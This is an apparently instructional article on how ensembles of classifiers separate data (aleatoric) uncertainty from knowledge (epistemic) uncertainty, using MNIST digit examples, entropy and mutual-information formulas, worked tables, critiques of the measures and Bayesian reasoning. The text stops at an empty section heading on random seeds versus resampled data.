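# Ensemble disagreement on ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs: why knowledge uncertainty and data uncertainty respond differently, and how to test it

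## Three kinds of input and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as handwritten digits into 0 to 9 or chest X-rays into diagnoses. It learns the task from training data, a set of labeled examples. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and for each input they return class probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. A classifier can have two unrelated reasons to be unsure of an input. The input may be ambiguous, so that two or more labels would each be right a good part of the time, or it may resemble nothing in the training data. To tell these cases apart, researchers often train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare the predictions of its members.

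Suppose a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, receives three images. One is a clear 7, one is a scrawl that people could reasonably read as either a 1 or a 7, and one is a photograph of a shoe. The classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit, so it has to divide all its probability among the digits whatever the image shows. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 interactive explainer, shows a shoe classified as a "2" with 100% confidence.

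Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and so of how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and an even split over all ten has 2.30. A good classifier's prediction should therefore have an entropy near zero for the clear 7 and near 0.69 for the scrawl.

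A single model's entropy on the shoe is unpredictable. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) recreated this example with ordinary MNIST digits, extra digits with several plausible labels, and pictures of clothing that were not in the training data. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. It was useless on the clothing, because models trained on the same data could give the same picture a low entropy, a high one or anything in between. So a low entropy from a single model does not rule out a shoe, and a high one could mean either a shoe or an ambiguous digit.

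### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Data uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data. Classes overlap in regions of inputs where more than one label has a substantial probability of being correct, as with the scrawl. Knowledge uncertainty comes from the model's lack of information about an input, and the shoe is an extreme case. Much of the literature uses the terms aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) for data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty for knowledge uncertainty. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) gives both sets of names.

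Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

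Mukhoti and colleagues describe knowledge uncertainty as high for a previously unseen input and lower once the model has trained on that input. More training data does not reduce data uncertainty in this way. A thousand more labels for scrawls like the one above would be roughly half 1s and half 7s, and the right prediction would still be an even split. They also point out that data uncertainty is meaningful only for in-domain inputs, those from the same distribution as the training data. It is undefined for a shoe shown to a digit classifier, because there is no correct answer to how often a shoe is a 3 rather than an 8.

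Researchers agree more on the idea than on the terms for it. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) distinguished data uncertainty from model uncertainty, which concerns the right parameters given a finite training set, and from distributional uncertainty, which arises when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. They called data uncertainty a "known-unknown" and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) used "knowledge uncertainty" as another name for both epistemic and distributional uncertainty.

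The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the input and the family of models, so data uncertainty is "irreducible" only for a given choice of both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate how two classes that overlap when the classifier has one measurement can become separable when it has two. If the digit classifier also received a recording of the pen's movement, many 1s and 7s that look identical on paper would stop being ambiguous. But the learning problem would be harder and need more data, so knowledge uncertainty would go up as data uncertainty went down. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

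### The pattern an ensemble should show

An ensemble offers a way to estimate both kinds for a single input. The averaged prediction is the mean of the members' class probabilities, and its entropy is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' separate predictions estimates data uncertainty, and the rest of the total, which is there only if the members differ, estimates knowledge uncertainty. For the three images the expected pattern is this:

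| Input | What the members predict | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | Each puts nearly everything on 7 (confident agreement) | Low | Low | Low |
| Scrawl between 1 and 7 | Each puts about half on 1 and half on 7 (agreement on being unsure) | High | High | Low |
| Shoe | One is nearly certain of a 2, another of an 8, another of a 5 (contradiction) | High | Low | High |

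*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the cases in the last two rows to a patient consulting several doctors. In one case, every doctor is too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and in the other, the doctors make contradictory diagnoses. The patient ends up unsure in both cases, but would do different things next.

The averaged prediction alone is not enough to tell which case has occurred. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. A person who is certain the coin is fair predicts heads with probability one half, and so does a person who knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias, considering them all equally likely. Averaging the ensemble members' predictions likewise hides the difference between an ambiguous scrawl and an unfamiliar shoe, so the separate predictions must be kept until their spread has been measured.

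Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales illustrated this pattern in a figure that later papers often adapt. With three classes, any set of class probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each ensemble member contributes one point per input. The points cluster in a corner in the panel titled "Confident Prediction", cluster at the centre in "Data Uncertainty", and scatter widely over the triangle in "Knowledge Uncertainty". The points' position shows how ambiguous the input is to the members, and their spread shows how much the members disagree. Ten digits would need a shape with ten corners, but it can be read the same way. In a triangle with corners 1, 7 and 2, the scrawl's points would sit close together halfway along the side from 1 to 7.

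Predictions can scatter in more than one way. Heiss and colleagues draw two examples with fifty members each, one with the points clustered in all three corners of the triangle and the other with the points spread all over it. Strictly, the first pattern would mean that the input is certainly unambiguous and the members only disagree on the answer, while the second would leave even the degree of ambiguity uncertain. They advise reading both simply as high knowledge uncertainty. This seems sensible, since predictions from a few members on an input far from their training data are poor evidence about ambiguity.

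Malinin and colleagues caption their panels as "desired" behaviours. They take a Bayesian view, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters before any data, and ends with a posterior, the distribution after seeing the training data. The ensemble members are samples from that posterior. The aim is to choose the prior so that the members agree on in-domain inputs and differ increasingly as inputs move away from the training data. If the prior is badly chosen, the members may not behave this way. Malinin and Gales had already warned in 2018 that for networks with tens of millions of parameters, a suitable prior is difficult to find and the desired behaviour is hard to guarantee.

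Ensemble members can be right to agree far from the training data. Heiss and colleagues note that if the correct scores are known to be a linear function of the input, a model may be justified in extrapolating with high confidence in some directions. Members trained on digits are usually expected to contradict each other on a shoe because training constrains them little so far from the digits, but weak constraints don't force them to differ. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that disagreement cannot reliably separate in-domain inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, which come from a different distribution, even when the shift is large.

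Knowledge uncertainty can also be high on in-domain inputs. Malinin and colleagues attribute it both to inputs from a different distribution and to inputs from in-domain regions that the training data cover only sparsely. Suppose the training set has only a few 7s with a bar through the stem. A barred 7 is in-domain, because the process that produced the training set occasionally produces one. But the ensemble members have seen few examples, so one may lean towards 7 and another towards 2. An alarm that rejects every input with high knowledge uncertainty as "not a digit" would reject this one, although a few dozen more labelled examples would have resolved the disagreement.

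### What each kind of uncertainty calls for

If the classifier must answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument against distinguishing knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty, which is that a decision-maker who has to bet needs only the averaged prediction. The argument is no longer convincing when the decision-maker has other options, such as declining to answer or gathering information first.

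de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give a pair of cases from photography. When the object is plainly visible but unfamiliar to the model, the sensible step is to ask a person or a better model. When something hides the object, the remedy is a new picture, because a person looking at the old one has no more to go on than the classifier had. In the digit example a clerk recognises the shoe instantly and is as stuck as the classifier on the scrawl. To resolve the scrawl, someone has to ask the writer.

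The same reasoning applies to active learning, where the developer chooses which new examples to spend money labeling. Malinin and colleagues advise collecting examples from regions of high knowledge uncertainty and not from regions of high data uncertainty. A tutorial by the medical-imaging team CREATIS-MYRIAD (2026) applies this distinction to hospitals. High data uncertainty confirms to the clinician that a case is difficult and that other tests might clear it up. High knowledge uncertainty is a warning that the prediction is unreliable, and it marks the case as a useful addition to the training set.

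The sources appear to conflict on when to involve people. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) recommends human judgement where data uncertainty is high and more data where knowledge uncertainty is high. De Jong and colleagues see no benefit in passing an image with high data uncertainty to a person. The disagreement depends on whether the person has information the model lacks. Someone who only looks at the same blurred image has none to add. But the 2026 study concerns models that first predict human-readable concepts and then a label from those, and a person can add information by correcting an ambiguous concept.

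A classifier can abstain in both situations, and researchers have long had separate names for them. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) ties the first to regions where the label is ambiguous and the second to regions with little or no training data. By that definition, the barred 7 and the shoe are both cases for novelty rejection.

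*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift in Facial Expression Recognition* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) applies the distinction to photographs of faces. Ten people had voted on the emotion in each photograph, which gave an independent measure of how ambiguous each face was. The five-member ensemble first sends any image whose knowledge uncertainty exceeds a threshold to human review as out-of-distribution (OOD). Among the rest, it reports faces with high data uncertainty as ambiguous and labels the others. A threshold on a single score can't separate ambiguous faces from OOD images, because both score high. At the same rate of rejecting OOD images, the two-threshold rule kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous in-domain faces as a single-score rule.

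The two estimates behind that gain are only partly separate. The data-uncertainty estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the voters' disagreement, but the knowledge-uncertainty estimate also reached 0.59, so it too rose on faces that were ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. To imitate unfamiliar inputs, Inoshita and Ueno corrupted the photographs with noise, blur and similar effects. Even at the highest severity, a corrupted face had higher knowledge uncertainty than a clean one only about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Corruption is also an imperfect substitute for an unfamiliar object such as a shoe, because heavy blur both makes an image unlike the training data and destroys information. Since the rule checks knowledge uncertainty first, a face blurred beyond recognition tends to go to a human reviewer, who can do little except ask for another photograph.

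## Computing the two uncertainties from the members' predictions

A rule with two thresholds, like the one Inoshita and Ueno used on faces, needs two numbers for every input. Both come from the members' class probabilities, by arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet:

1. Average the members' probabilities class by class.
2. Take the entropy of that average (total uncertainty).
3. Average the entropies of the members' own predictions (data uncertainty).
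4. Subtract the data uncertainty from the total to get the knowledge uncertainty.

Write $p_m(c)$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$, $M$ for the number of members and $q(c)$ for the averaged prediction. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$, where a class with zero probability adds nothing. In symbols, the four steps amount to

$$\text{knowledge} = H(q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m).$$

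### Why the difference measures disagreement

The last step looks like a leftover, but it equals the members' average distance from the averaged prediction. The distance in question is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_m(c)\,\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{q(c)}.$$

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the label that occurs. The KL divergence is the average extra penalty for predicting $q$ instead of $p_m$ when the labels follow $p_m$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

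Splitting the logarithm turns the divergence into $-H(p_m) - \sum_c p_m(c)\ln q(c)$. When this is averaged over the members, the first term becomes minus the data uncertainty. In the second term only $p_m(c)$ varies from member to member, and its mean is $q(c)$, so the term becomes $-\sum_c q(c)\ln q(c)$, which is the total uncertainty. The mean KL divergence is therefore total minus data uncertainty, and it is zero only when every member makes the same prediction. The argument fails if step 1 averages the networks' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, instead of averaging the probabilities.

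### Five worked cases

Take a classifier with only three classes, the digits 7, 1 and 2, and an ensemble of three members. All values are in nats.

| Input | Members' probabilities for 7, 1 and 2 | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | All (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Scrawl, exact agreement | All (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0 |
| Scrawl, mild disagreement | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), (0.30, 0.68, 0.02) | 0.777 | 0.721 | 0.056 |
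| Shoe, contradiction | Each gives 0.96 to a different digit and 0.02 to the others | 1.099 | 0.196 | 0.903 |
| Shoe, every member undecided | All (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

We can check the contradiction against the KL formula. The averaged prediction is one third for each digit. For the member that favours 7, the 7 contributes 0.96 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.333) = 1.015 and each of the other digits contributes 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.333) = −0.056, for a total of 0.903. By symmetry, the other members have the same total, so the mean is also 0.903.

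Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the mild case represents a scrawl more realistically than exact agreement does. Its averaged prediction and total uncertainty are the same as when all the members agree. One member leans towards 7 and another towards 1, but the knowledge uncertainty is only 0.056, about 7% of the total and a sixteenth of the value for the contradiction. A threshold that separates scrawls from shoes therefore has to be above zero.

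The measure fails in the undecided case. Each member spreads its probability evenly over the three digits, which seems the most reasonable prediction for a shoe, and the knowledge uncertainty is zero because the members agree. A rule that sends inputs with high knowledge uncertainty to a person would let this shoe through and report it as an ambiguous digit. No calculation on the predictions can fix this, because a good ensemble would give the same nine probabilities to an image that really could be any of the three digits. Unfamiliar inputs get high knowledge uncertainty only when the members make confident wrong predictions that differ from each other.

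### Where the formula came from

The formula was first used for active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the most informative unlabelled example, the one whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior the most. Calculating this directly takes a lot of computation, because the posterior covers a great many parameters and must be updated separately for each candidate example and each label it might have.

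They got around this by using the fact that a label carries exactly as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. They could therefore compute this shared amount, the mutual information, from entropies of class probabilities alone, as in the four steps above. It is high when the model as a whole is unsure of the label but individual parameter settings are confident in different labels, so they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

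*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used the same difference to split a prediction's uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy with the parameters held fixed, and the epistemic part is the remainder. The models predicted numbers rather than classes. One test used 750 training points from a curve whose noise varied along its length, with many points at the edges and in the centre and few in between. The epistemic part was high where points were scarce, but the total did not pick out those regions. The paper also gives a version that splits variance instead of entropy.

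### Limits built into the arithmetic

Knowledge uncertainty cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from the fact that knowledge uncertainty is the mutual information between the predicted label and the identity of the member that predicted it, which cannot exceed the entropy of either. With three members and three classes, the maximum is 1.099, so the contradiction in the table reaches 82% of it. With five members classifying ten digits, knowledge uncertainty can reach 1.609, while total uncertainty can reach 2.303.

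*Position* derives a related limit. If each label is scored by the member that gives it the highest probability, total uncertainty can exceed the resulting average penalty by at most ln M. Once the members disagree about as much as they can, stranger inputs no longer raise the score, so quite different degrees of unfamiliarity can produce similar values. The paper also notes that the members' spread reflects only the hypotheses they represent, a limitation that a better calculation would not remove.

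The data uncertainty limits how large the knowledge uncertainty can be, because their sum, the total uncertainty, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. If three members have an average entropy of 0.777 on a three-class problem, the knowledge uncertainty can be at most 0.322, however much they disagree. If the data uncertainty is at its maximum, as in the undecided case, the knowledge uncertainty is zero. An unfamiliar input on which the members disagree but are each unsure will therefore get a lower knowledge uncertainty than one on which they disagree confidently.

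Small ensembles underestimate knowledge uncertainty on average. Suppose that half of all networks trained on the digits would assign probability 1 to the shoe being a 2, and the other half would assign probability 1 to it being an 8. A very large ensemble would give a knowledge uncertainty of 0.693. An ensemble of two is equally likely to give zero, because its members agree, or 0.693, because they disagree. Its average is 0.347, half the right value. Christensen and colleagues show that the expected estimate never falls as members are added, provided the members are drawn independently from the same distribution of networks. The error comes entirely from the estimate of total uncertainty, since averaging a few members' entropies gives an unbiased estimate of data uncertainty.

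They correct for this with the jackknife, a standard statistical method that recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn. With $\hat K$ for the ordinary estimate from $M$ members and $\hat K_{-i}$ for the estimate without member $i$, the corrected value is

$$M\hat K - \frac{M-1}{M}\sum_i \hat K_{-i}.$$

The correction needs no further runs of the networks. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST, it kept the average knowledge uncertainty mostly flat as the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer members than classes. The corrected value estimates the result for an unlimited ensemble, so it can exceed the cap for a small one. For the contradiction in the table it is 1.546, above the maximum of 1.099 for three members or three classes. The corrected value is useful for comparing average uncertainty between ensembles of different sizes, but unreliable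 for a single input. The size problem matters in practice because training networks takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual number of networks as five to ten.

Some combinations of data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty are impossible when the members are confident. If three members are each completely certain, data uncertainty is zero and knowledge uncertainty can only be 0 (all agree), 0.637 (one disagrees) or 1.099 (each predicts a different class). Any value in between requires at least one member to be less than certain, which adds data uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues show that the gap containing these impossible combinations extends up to a data uncertainty of ln 2 divided by the number of members, which is 0.231 for three members, 0.139 for five and 0.069 for ten.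 They proved the exact shape of the gap's boundary for two classes. For more classes, the shape is a conjecture supported by their simulations.

The gap matters most where all the members are nearly certain. Suppose four of five members give 7 a probability of 100%, and the fifth gives 99% to 7 and 1% to 1. The data uncertainty is 0.011 and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.003. In a two-class problem, no other five predictions with the same total uncertainty would give more knowledge uncertainty. So when an ensemble is this confident, the data uncertainty must be larger, whatever the cause of the remaining doubt. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and Christensen and colleagues suggest this partly explains why measured disagreement shrinks in them.

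### Is disagreement the same as ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which concerns a model that knows nothing. They consider two classes, so a prediction is a single number, the probability of the positive class. They represent what a model knows by a distribution over that number, and an ensemble is a small sample from such a distribution. By the usual convention, complete ignorance is a distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1, as for the person who knew nothing about the coin's bias. This differs from the undecided case above, where every member gives the same even split. Wimmer and colleagues would expect knowledge uncertainty to be highest under complete ignorance. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum for two classes is 1, but knowledge uncertainty is only 0.28, and the other 0.72 counts as data uncertainty.

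Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 when half the distribution's weight is at 0 and half is at 1. Someone with this distribution is sure that the input determines the label but doesn't know which label it is. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this person knows something, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They also find that its value depends on where the predictions lie as well as on how widely they spread. An even spread from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04, while an equally wide one from 0.45 to 0.85 gives 0.08.

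Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, defend a measure of knowledge uncertainty that is highest when the plausible predictions are split between the two extremes. They imagine a machine with a button that lights either a red or a green signal, and a user who is sure that the colour will always be the same but doesn't know which it will be. Before the first press, the user is as uncertain as possible about the colour, and a single press removes all the uncertainty. They say that knowledge uncertainty depends on how different the plausible predictions are, not on how many there are.

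Their view seems more useful for telling a scrawl from a shoe, because this kind of conflict is the expected response to a shoe. But Wimmer and colleagues are right that the score does not detect other kinds of ignorance, and the undecided ensemble is the extreme example. One of the failings they list does not seem to hold. They say that knowledge uncertainty need not grow when the predictions spread further around the same mean, but their example changes the mean. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), who also co-wrote the critique, show that more spread around a fixed mean never lowers knowledge uncertainty.

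Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts. The estimate of data uncertainty is an average over the members' current predictions, so poor predictions can push it above or below the true value. For a model that has seen no data, ideal measures of total and knowledge uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures have the same scale, subtracting one from the other gives a data uncertainty of zero, even for an ambiguous input. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total minus knowledge uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the true data uncertainty.

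*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision theory to choose a measure of uncertainty. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action, given their current beliefs, where the loss depends on what happens after they act. The measure therefore depends on the decision. For example, uncertainty is entropy if the action is to forecast probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual label, and it is variance if the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error.

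Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of the uncertainty as the amount it would be expected to fall if the model trained on unlimited further data, and the irreducible part as what would remain. These parts add up to the total by definition, but they depend on how someone would collect the new data and how the model would learn from them. The members' current predictions contain neither piece of information, so the paper treats mutual information as an estimate of the reducible part, and a potentially bad one.

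The estimate of knowledge uncertainty can be far too low, as with the 7 that has a bar through its stem. Suppose three members have seen very few of these and all predict (0.50, 0.48, 0.02). Because they agree, their estimated knowledge uncertainty is zero. If a few dozen more labelled examples brought them all to (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), total uncertainty would fall from 0.777 to 0.196, a reduction of 0.581 that the estimate did not predict.

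Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this kind of error in models simple enough to calculate exactly, trained on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. The estimate could be far off with few observations, because the model was then bad at simulating the data it had yet to see. The estimate improved with more observations.

In the settings they studied, total uncertainty was the better estimate of the long-run reduction, yet BALD chose better training examples. Their explanation is that mutual information tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues originally used it for. They don't claim that this holds in general, but it is a good reason to judge the score by how well it does a particular job rather than by its name.

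### Other measures of disagreement

The main alternative compares the members with each other instead of with their average. Schweighofer and colleagues argued for it in 2023 because the averaged prediction may match no plausible model. In the contradiction above, the average is an even split, which is far from every member's prediction. Their measure is the KL divergence from one member to another, averaged over all pairs (including each member with itself, which adds zero). It equals the mutual information plus the mean KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the averaged prediction to each member, so it is always at least as large as the mutual information. The measure of data uncertainty stays the same.

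Pairwise KL has no upper limit, so it doesn't saturate, but it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. For the contradiction, if each member's confidence rises from 0.96 to 0.9998, with the remaining probability split equally among the other classes, the mutual information goes from 0.90 to 1.10 and the pairwise KL from 2.43 to 6.14. Pairwise KL is infinite if one member gives zero probability to a class that another gives a nonzero probability. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer et al., 2024) sets out nine related measures, which differ in which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the truth. Only those that use the averaged prediction as the stand-in are guaranteed to be finite. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey lists a pairwise version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two predictions with their average and so cannot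 exceed ln 2.

Hofman and colleagues change the loss instead. In their family of measures, total uncertainty is the loss to expect from announcing the averaged prediction when any of the members might be right. Data uncertainty is the loss that would remain if one knew which member was right. The logarithmic loss gives the standard entropy measures. Two other choices are common:

- **Brier loss** is the squared error of the class probabilities. The total uncertainty is $1 - \sum_c q(c)^2$, and the knowledge uncertainty is the mean squared distance between the members and the averaged prediction.
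- **Zero-one loss** counts only whether the top class is right. The total is one minus the highest averaged probability. The knowledge uncertainty is the average amount by which a member's probability for its own favourite class exceeds its probability for the ensemble's favourite.

The next table applies four measures to the same predictions. The scales differ, so the comparison to make is down each column.

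| Members' predictions | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 0.96 sure of a different digit | 0.903 | 2.426 | 0.589 | 0.627 |
| (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), (0.30, 0.68, 0.02) | 0.056 | 0.116 | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.113 | 0.301 | 0.071 | 0 |
| All (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

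In the third row every member favours 7, but their confidence varies widely. The zero-one version is zero because the members choose the same label. The other three measures are higher for this row than for the second, where the disagreement is mild but one member would change the answer. With the logarithmic and Brier losses, knowledge uncertainty is zero only when the members' predictions are identical. None of the four measures helps with the undecided ensemble.

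The best measure depends on the use. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to score the answers, is the best guide for deciding when to abstain. For active learning they preferred the version based on zero-one loss, with which models learned most from a given number of labels on MNIST and two sets of medical images. They attributed this to the measure ignoring disagreements that leave the predicted label unchanged. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar images in their experiments, but Schweighofer and colleagues had found pairwise KL better in most of their 2023 comparisons, so the ranking for that use is not settled.

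Active learning has produced conflicting results too. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) trained five-member ensembles on MNIST, starting from 20 labelled digits and adding five at a time. Mutual information was the best of the knowledge measures and pairwise KL was among the worst, but total uncertainty did as well as mutual information. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, total uncertainty and data uncertainty both beat every knowledge measure. Hofman and colleagues' main comparison included only knowledge measures, so it doesn't show whether their zero-one version would beat the entropy of the averaged prediction.

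## Why members should agree near the training data and differ away from it

The formulas for knowledge uncertainty measure disagreement on any input, but they don't explain why members should disagree on the shoe and not on the scrawl. The usual explanation is Bayesian. It treats each member as a sample from the posterior, so it depends on which parameter settings remain plausible given the training labels.

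### What the training labels rule out

Bayes' rule gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability it assigned to the training labels. The likelihood has one factor per training example, so a setting that predicts badly on a common kind of input loses weight quickly. Suppose the training set has 20 similar, clear 7s. A setting that gives each of them a 90% chance of being a 7 gains a factor of 1.8 per image over a setting that gives 50%, or about 127,000 over all 20 images. Nearly all samples from the posterior will therefore recognise clear 7s and agree on a new one.

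On scrawls that are 1s half the time and 7s the other half, settings that predict an even split fit the labels best. After ten scrawls, five with each label, a setting that gives 50% to 7 makes the labels 165 times as likely as one that gives 90%, because the confident setting gives each of the five 1s a probability of only 10%. The 50% setting makes the labels only 1.2 times as likely as a setting that gives 60%, so sampled members would still vary around the even split. After 100 labels, again evenly divided, the 50% setting makes them 7.7 times as likely as the 60% setting, and the members cluster more tightly. More data makes the members surer of the probabilities even though the scrawls remain just as ambiguous.

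The training data contain only digits, so the likelihood has no factor for shoes. If two parameter settings give the same probabilities to every training digit, the data multiply their prior probabilities by the same number, and the ratio between them doesn't change. One setting may classify a shoe as a 2 and the other as an 8, and the training digits can't distinguish between them, however many there are. If the prior includes settings that treat shoes in many different ways, so does the posterior, and samples from it will disagree about shoes.

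### One region with 0, 10 and 100 labels

We can calculate this exactly for a region of inputs where the only possible labels are 1 and 7. Let $\mu$ be the unknown probability of a 7 there. A flat prior makes every value of $\mu$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After we observe some labels, Bayes' rule gives a Beta posterior with density proportional to $\mu^{a-1}(1-\mu)^{b-1}$, where $a$ is one plus the number of 7s and $b$ is one plus the number of 1s. Each member of an ensemble sampled from this posterior has its own value of $\mu$.

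The averaged prediction for 7 is $a/(a+b)$. Data uncertainty is the entropy of a single member's prediction, averaged over the Beta distribution. Malinin and Gales derive it for any number of classes, and for two classes it is

$$\text{data} = \frac{a}{a+b}\big[\psi(a+b+1)-\psi(a+1)\big] + \frac{b}{a+b}\big[\psi(a+b+1)-\psi(b+1)\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function whose differences are short sums when the arguments are whole numbers. When the labels split evenly, $a = b$, the total uncertainty is $\ln 2$, and subtracting the data uncertainty leaves

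$$\text{knowledge} = \ln 2 - \left(\frac{1}{a+1} + \frac{1}{a+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{2a}\right).$$

With no labels, $a = 1$ and the sum has the single term 1/2. With ten labels, $a = 6$ and its terms run from 1/7 to 1/12. The last two rows of the table give the results when every label is a 7.

| Labels in the region | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Five 7s, five 1s | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
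| Fifty 7s, fifty 1s | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.0049 |
| Ten 7s | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| One hundred 7s | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.0041 |

The first three rows have the same evenly split averaged prediction and the same total uncertainty, but they differ in how much a new label would change the prediction. With no labels, a single 7 would move it from 0.50 to 0.67. After 100 evenly divided labels, a single 7 would move it from 0.500 to 0.505. Knowledge uncertainty depends mainly on the number of labels and hardly on which way they fall. Ten labels bring it to 0.040 or 0.035, depending on the split.

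Wimmer and colleagues objected to the case in the first row, where knowledge uncertainty is only 28% of the total. For members to contradict each other as strongly as expected on a shoe, the prior has to favour values of $\mu$ near 0 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.1, for example, knowledge uncertainty before any labels is 0.558, or 81% of the total.

### Are trained networks samples from a posterior?

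Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large neural network. The most common substitute is a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design and training data. They differ only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights and the order in which they see the examples.

Researchers disagree about whether training networks separately counts as sampling from a posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) summarises the earlier positions. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that, under common priors, the posterior concentrates around the settings that fit best, so separately trained networks are approximate samples from it. Wild and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with an explicit reward for diversity. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies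 deep ensembles to El Niño, notes that each member sits at a local peak of the posterior, so even infinitely many members would not reproduce the whole distribution. It adds that deep ensembles still outperform methods that fit a simple distribution to the posterior. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the approximation is decent only if there are enough members and they vary enough.

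Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian, with a prior learned from the data. If all the parameter settings that a prior allows fit the training data equally well, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble of best-fitting networks is then the posterior for a prior that puts all its probability on those networks. They concede that such a prior may be too strong. The result also doesn't guarantee any disagreement, because a prior with all its probability on one best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions, and members sampled from it would always agree.

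### Random seeds compared with resampled data

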